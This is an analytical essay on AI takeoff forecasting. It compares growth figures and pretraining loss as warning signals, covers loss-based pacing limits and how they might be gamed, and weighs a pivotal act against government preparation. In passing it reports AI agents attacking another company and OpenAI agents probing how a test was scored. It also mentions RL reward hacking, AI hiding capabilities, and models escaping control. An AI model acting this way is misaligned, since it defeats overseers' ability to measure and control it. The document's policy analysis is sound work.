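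It doesn't establish that he is right about the point of no return. As far as anyone can tell, the break-in was not such a point, and growth could still accelerate before people lose control. Christiano also expected the first signs to appear in places like computer manufacturing and data centres, and the 37% rise in equipment investment fits that description. An official who had watched that figure instead of total output would have had some warning, but no warning that agents were about to attack another company.

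Yudkowsky was right that growth would stay near its trend, but events so far have been less abrupt than he expected in 2021. The public has seen AI take over more research tasks month by month, and a large failure has happened without killing anyone. The pace could still change quickly, and the next failure may not be as mild. But anyone who expected no visible warnings before a catastrophe was too pessimistic, even if they were right about GDP.

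### Loss as a shared limit

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to pace AI as well as to measure it. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI's behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to the proposal by publishing the company's loss curve.

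Loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which weakens as algorithms get better, because any improvement in pretraining shows up in the loss. Loss also improves fairly smoothly and has remained useful after models solved many of the tests researchers used before.

Limits on pretraining don't restrict how companies improve their models afterward. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would lose force as companies turned to reasoning. Using 19 open models, Ivanov found that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year even among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though estimates of the remaining speed range from 35% to 75% of the current speed. Ivanov isn't sure this applies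 to the leading companies, and a cap would give them a reason to put more effort into work after pretraining than anyone does now.

Those stages may also be riskier. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. RL rewards results, so it can teach a model to get a high score by means its developers didn't want. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to find out how a test was scored.

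Companies would also shift their computing power to whatever work the rules still allowed. This happened inside OpenAI in August, when it restricted experiments with its newest model, Astra, to more secure systems. Computing power for Astra experiments fell by 59% the following week, but computing power for other models rose by about 85% of that drop. Under a limit on loss, a company could develop better training methods while it waited, then make a large jump as soon as it could cross the limit. Davidson's "dry tinder" poses the same problem for Plan A, but with chips instead of ideas.

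A developer might also make the loss itself look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some of the text it is supposed to predict, but it could be excellent at everything else. An inspector would notice that, but would find it harder to notice if a company left some material out of pretraining and taught it later, so that the model did badly on the official test and well in use.

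Comparisons between companies can also mislead without anyone intending it. A model that divides text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. Ivanov adjusted for this, and a regulator could do the same by measuring loss per character. The test would also need text that no company had trained on, so an outside body would probably have to choose the text and keep it secret. Mowshowitz suggests that each company start with the easier step of publishing how loss changes within its own family of models.

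Even with an honest measurement, regulators wouldn't know where to put the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's graph, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who knew that the next model would have 5% lower perplexity still wouldn't know whether it could break into a bank. Developers would have to stop at intervals to test directly for dangerous abilities, using the loss to decide how often to stop.

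## How the two yardsticks compare as guides to decisions

In 2026, AI research sped up while world growth stayed ordinary. In their 2021 debates, Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an unaligned AI could end human control, and they seemed to disagree mainly about what the world would look like shortly before that. This difference matters, though one reader of the debates couldn't see why it should matter much, because the state of the world at that point affects who could still act, and therefore whether anyone would need a pivotal act.

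### How takeoff changes the case for a pivotal act

In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for between three months and two years, and that somebody would have to use that time to stop the rest. A two-year treaty negotiation that began only after the first AGI would finish too late, or only just in time.

Ngo expected AI to first create great wealth and many scientific advances, which would make people take AGI much more seriously. Nate Soares, who moderated, guessed that Ngo imagined governments facing the problem after a couple of warning shots and a century's worth of progress in ten years. Yudkowsky, in Soares's summary, imagined them facing it "the day after tomorrow".

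A slow takeoff would give governments more time and researchers a longer period with AI that is useful but not yet able to take over. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gives a reason to expect such a period. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hide what they can do. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design molecular machines. However, he doesn't expect people to agree about what they have seen, and he thinks there may be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a substantial risk of catastrophe every year.

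A slow takeoff also wouldn't be enough to change Yudkowsky's mind. In 2021, he imagined a scenario in which a language model persuades voters to open borders and allow more house building, and world output doubles in four years as a result. Somebody then builds a real AGI, and everyone still dies. In this story, growth is a clear warning, but nobody uses the time to prevent the last step to AGI.

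The speed of takeoff affects institutions' chances of responding well only if seeing change early would help them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they have a 50% chance if change is visible early and a 10% chance if it is visible late. Someone who thinks early change is 70% likely should give institutions a 38% chance. Someone who thinks it is 20% likely should give them 18%, and will find the case for a pivotal act more persuasive. But if institutions have a 10% chance either way, the speed of takeoff makes no difference to their chances. People with that view have to argue about governments, because growth forecasts won't help them much.

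### Four cases

In the table, "early" means people outside the AI companies can see large changes years before the point of no return. Institutions respond well if they restrain dangerous projects, so a treaty without enforcement doesn't count.

| Case | Strategy it favours | Who expects or hopes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Early, good response | Build up regulation and international agreements as the evidence improves | Ngo, at the start of the 2021 conversations |
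| Early, bad response | Use AI for alignment research, demonstrate the danger, and seek pacts between companies | Christiano thinks this quite possible |
| Late, good response | Agree on measures in advance, and act on direct signs of AI progress | MIRI and the AI Futures Project work towards it, without predicting it |
| Late, bad response | A pivotal act, if anyone can align an AI to perform it | Yudkowsky in 2021 |

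Ngo tried to estimate how much competent effort different policies would take. He guessed that the United States and China could keep other countries from leading in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought the effort would be closer to that of the First World War. Chemical weapons were horrible and earned nobody much money, whereas AI is profitable, and governments would have to threaten their own allies to make them give it up.

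The researcher Carl Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a ban on chemical weapons. He noted that the Soviet Union had built an enormous biological weapons programme after promising not to, under a treaty with no provisions for verification. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips all depended on a single supply chain, which included machines from one company, ASML. He thought the world would need between two and ten years to rebuild that capability if it were lost. This made Yudkowsky somewhat less pessimistic about controlling chips, though he still thought it would take cooperation on the scale of the First World War.

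Ngo moved the other way, concluding that the risk from AI was higher than he had thought. He expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID-19, and possibly as much as into climate change, but on reflection he decided this was too little to justify his earlier optimism. He therefore gave less support to the top row of the table, which he had argued for.

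Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that any given government would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007. Ngo replied that someone in the 1930s could just as plausibly have predicted that people would be building nuclear weapons in their back yards within decades of the first one. Once governments learned how nuclear weapons are made, they found ways to control them, such as monitoring uranium enrichment. This is a good reason not to rule out institutions before the details are known. But nuclear weapons were visible to everyone from 1945, so the precedent is more helpful for the early cases than for the late ones.

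Doubts about institutions don't have to lead to support for a pivotal act. In 2019, Christiano thought it about 50% likely that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and COVID-19 made him less confident, yet he still prefers ordinary policy influence. According to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly and how effectively governments would respond.

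This objection is strongest if change comes early, because governments then have time to notice the laboratory. If change comes late and governments respond badly, they may not notice it, but the laboratory would also have very little time to make its AI safe. A pivotal act is therefore most likely to go wrong in the case where it seems most necessary, which is another reason to prepare governments before a crisis.

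### A timing test

Even an early signal can fail as an alarm if people take too long to report it or respond to it. If a signal appears in year *S*, statisticians take *L* years to report it, and governments then need *R* years to respond, the alarm works only if

*S* + *L* + *R* < *P*,

where *P* is the year of the point of no return. Suppose that growth accelerates in year 3, the figures take half a year to show it, and governments need two years to respond. They finish halfway through year 5, at 5.5 on this scale, so the point of no return has to come later than that.

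Half a year is a reasonable estimate of how long it would take to detect an acceleration in growth. American statisticians publish their first estimate of growth about a month after each quarter ends, but one fast quarter is weak evidence. A government that wanted to see two fast quarters would have to wait about seven months from the start of the acceleration.

Now suppose a direct measure of AI research gives a signal in year 1, and the same delays follow. Governments finish responding in year 3.5, two years sooner. The last column below assumes the point of no return is equally likely to come at any time between years 2 and 8.

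| Alarm | Signal | Delay | Response | Finished | Chance it is in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 42% |
| Direct measure | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 75% |
| Growth, with a response prepared in advance | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 67% |
| Direct measure that few officials believe | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 42% |

The bottom row shows how a direct measure could lose its advantage. Officials understand growth figures and generally trust them, but might argue for years about a capability index, especially if the underlying data are secret. If these arguments add two years to the response, the direct measure is no better than growth. Publishing data that outsiders can check would therefore help even if the signal came no earlier.

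Direct measures can also be slow. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled sometime after October 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until November 2026. If the delay were one year instead of half a year, the finish in the second row would move to year 4 and the chance would fall to 67%.

Preparation helps with either signal. If governments have already drafted the law, trained inspectors and agreed on how to share information, their response to economic growth might take six months instead of two years, and would then be almost as likely to come in time as an unprepared response to the earlier signal. Christiano says a clearer plan in advance would help if the alignment problem turns out to be severe and appears quickly, though people would still have to adapt it. A plan for governments would also help, even if it had to be adapted.

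The test assumes that the alarm will make people respond, but they may do nothing or start racing. Growth figures are especially likely to encourage racing because they measure the benefits of AI and leave out most of the dangers.

### Different mistakes

The pivotal-act test can lead people to reject useful work that doesn't end the danger by itself. In 2021, a funder applying the test strictly would have marked down a proposal to study the chip supply chain, because a study doesn't stop anyone from building an unsafe AI. But Shulman's knowledge of that supply chain changed what Yudkowsky thought a ban would require. Funders can partly avoid this mistake by asking what larger plan a project belongs to, though they may not know the answer when they have to decide.

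Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* also questions whether worlds that survive have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants, and doubts that Yudkowsky knows what successful plans look like in practice. If people usually succeed by correcting a rough plan as they go, a funder who insists on seeing a complete plan first will reject many projects that would have worked.

Judging a pivotal act also requires guessing humanity's chances of survival without it. Suppose a laboratory thinks its plan would give humanity a 10% chance of survival. The plan looks worth trying if the chance is otherwise 5%, and reckless if it is 20%. Nobody can measure the chance of survival with or without the plan. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the probability that some unexpected development would save humanity, Yudkowsky said it was less than 10% but doubted that such numbers were helpful. A laboratory that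 trusted Yudkowsky's low odds of survival could take a terrible risk that it would reject if it trusted Christiano's higher odds for ordinary policy.

Growth figures can falsely reassure people if AI becomes dangerous before it transforms the economy, or alarm them about a harmless boom. For example, output might grow very fast because of robots that build houses and solar panels but can't do AI research or deceive anyone. Stopping that boom would make people poorer without making them safer, and they might ignore the next alarm.

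These mistakes are not equally likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will bring about the point of no return within ten years. If it is going to, growth reaches 9% beforehand in 40% of cases. If it isn't, a harmless boom takes growth that high in 5% of cases. Then:

- If growth reaches 9%, the chance of danger rises from 20% to 67%.
- If growth stays below 9%, the chance falls only to about 14%.

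On these invented numbers, ordinary growth provides little reassurance, even though fast growth would be a good reason to worry. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that growth usually accelerates first would replace the 40% with about 80%, and ordinary growth would then lower the chance of danger to 5%. So people who disagree about takeoff should also disagree about how reassuring the 2026 figures are.

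Missing a real danger is also harder to correct than raising a false alarm. A government that stops a harmless boom can let it resume, but it can't reverse a dangerous one after the point of no return. The pivotal-act test can also lead to irreversible mistakes if a laboratory uses it to justify deploying an AI that it can't control. Rejecting a good grant proposal is much less serious, since another funder may pay for the work.

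### Choosing a goal and choosing when to act

The two yardsticks usually don't conflict. A government could adopt the pivotal-act test's goal, that no developer should be able to build a catastrophic AI, and use other signs to decide when to take each step towards it. It might open negotiations when AI doubles the pace of research at a leading company, and freeze the largest training runs when evaluators find that a model can escape control. Growth could serve as a late check. If it reached 9% before either sign appeared, officials would know they had been watching the wrong measures.

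The goal doesn't have to be a single act. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* favours the term "AI defense system" for protection against unaligned AI, because it leaves open what form the defence should take. Such a system would still need an aligned AI capable enough to be part of it, so this goal is more demanding than Christiano's list of helpful contributions. A planner who used this term could still ask whether a project helps to end the danger, without having to describe the decisive moment.

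The yardsticks compete when someone treats ordinary growth as a reason to postpone choosing a goal. They also can't be used entirely separately, because the time available limits which goals are realistic. A government that expects six months' warning can't rely on a treaty that takes two years. It has to start work on the treaty before the warning comes, or find a faster measure that gives it time to complete the treaty.

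For example, suppose that growth accelerates in year 3, the figures showing this come out in year 3.5, and the point of no return is due in year 5. A treaty that takes two years from the release of the figures would be ready in year 5.5, half a year too late. But if governments can impose a one-year freeze within three months of seeing the figures, and the freeze covers every dangerous project, the point of no return moves to year 6. The freeze would only delay the danger, but it could decide the outcome by giving governments time to finish the treaty.
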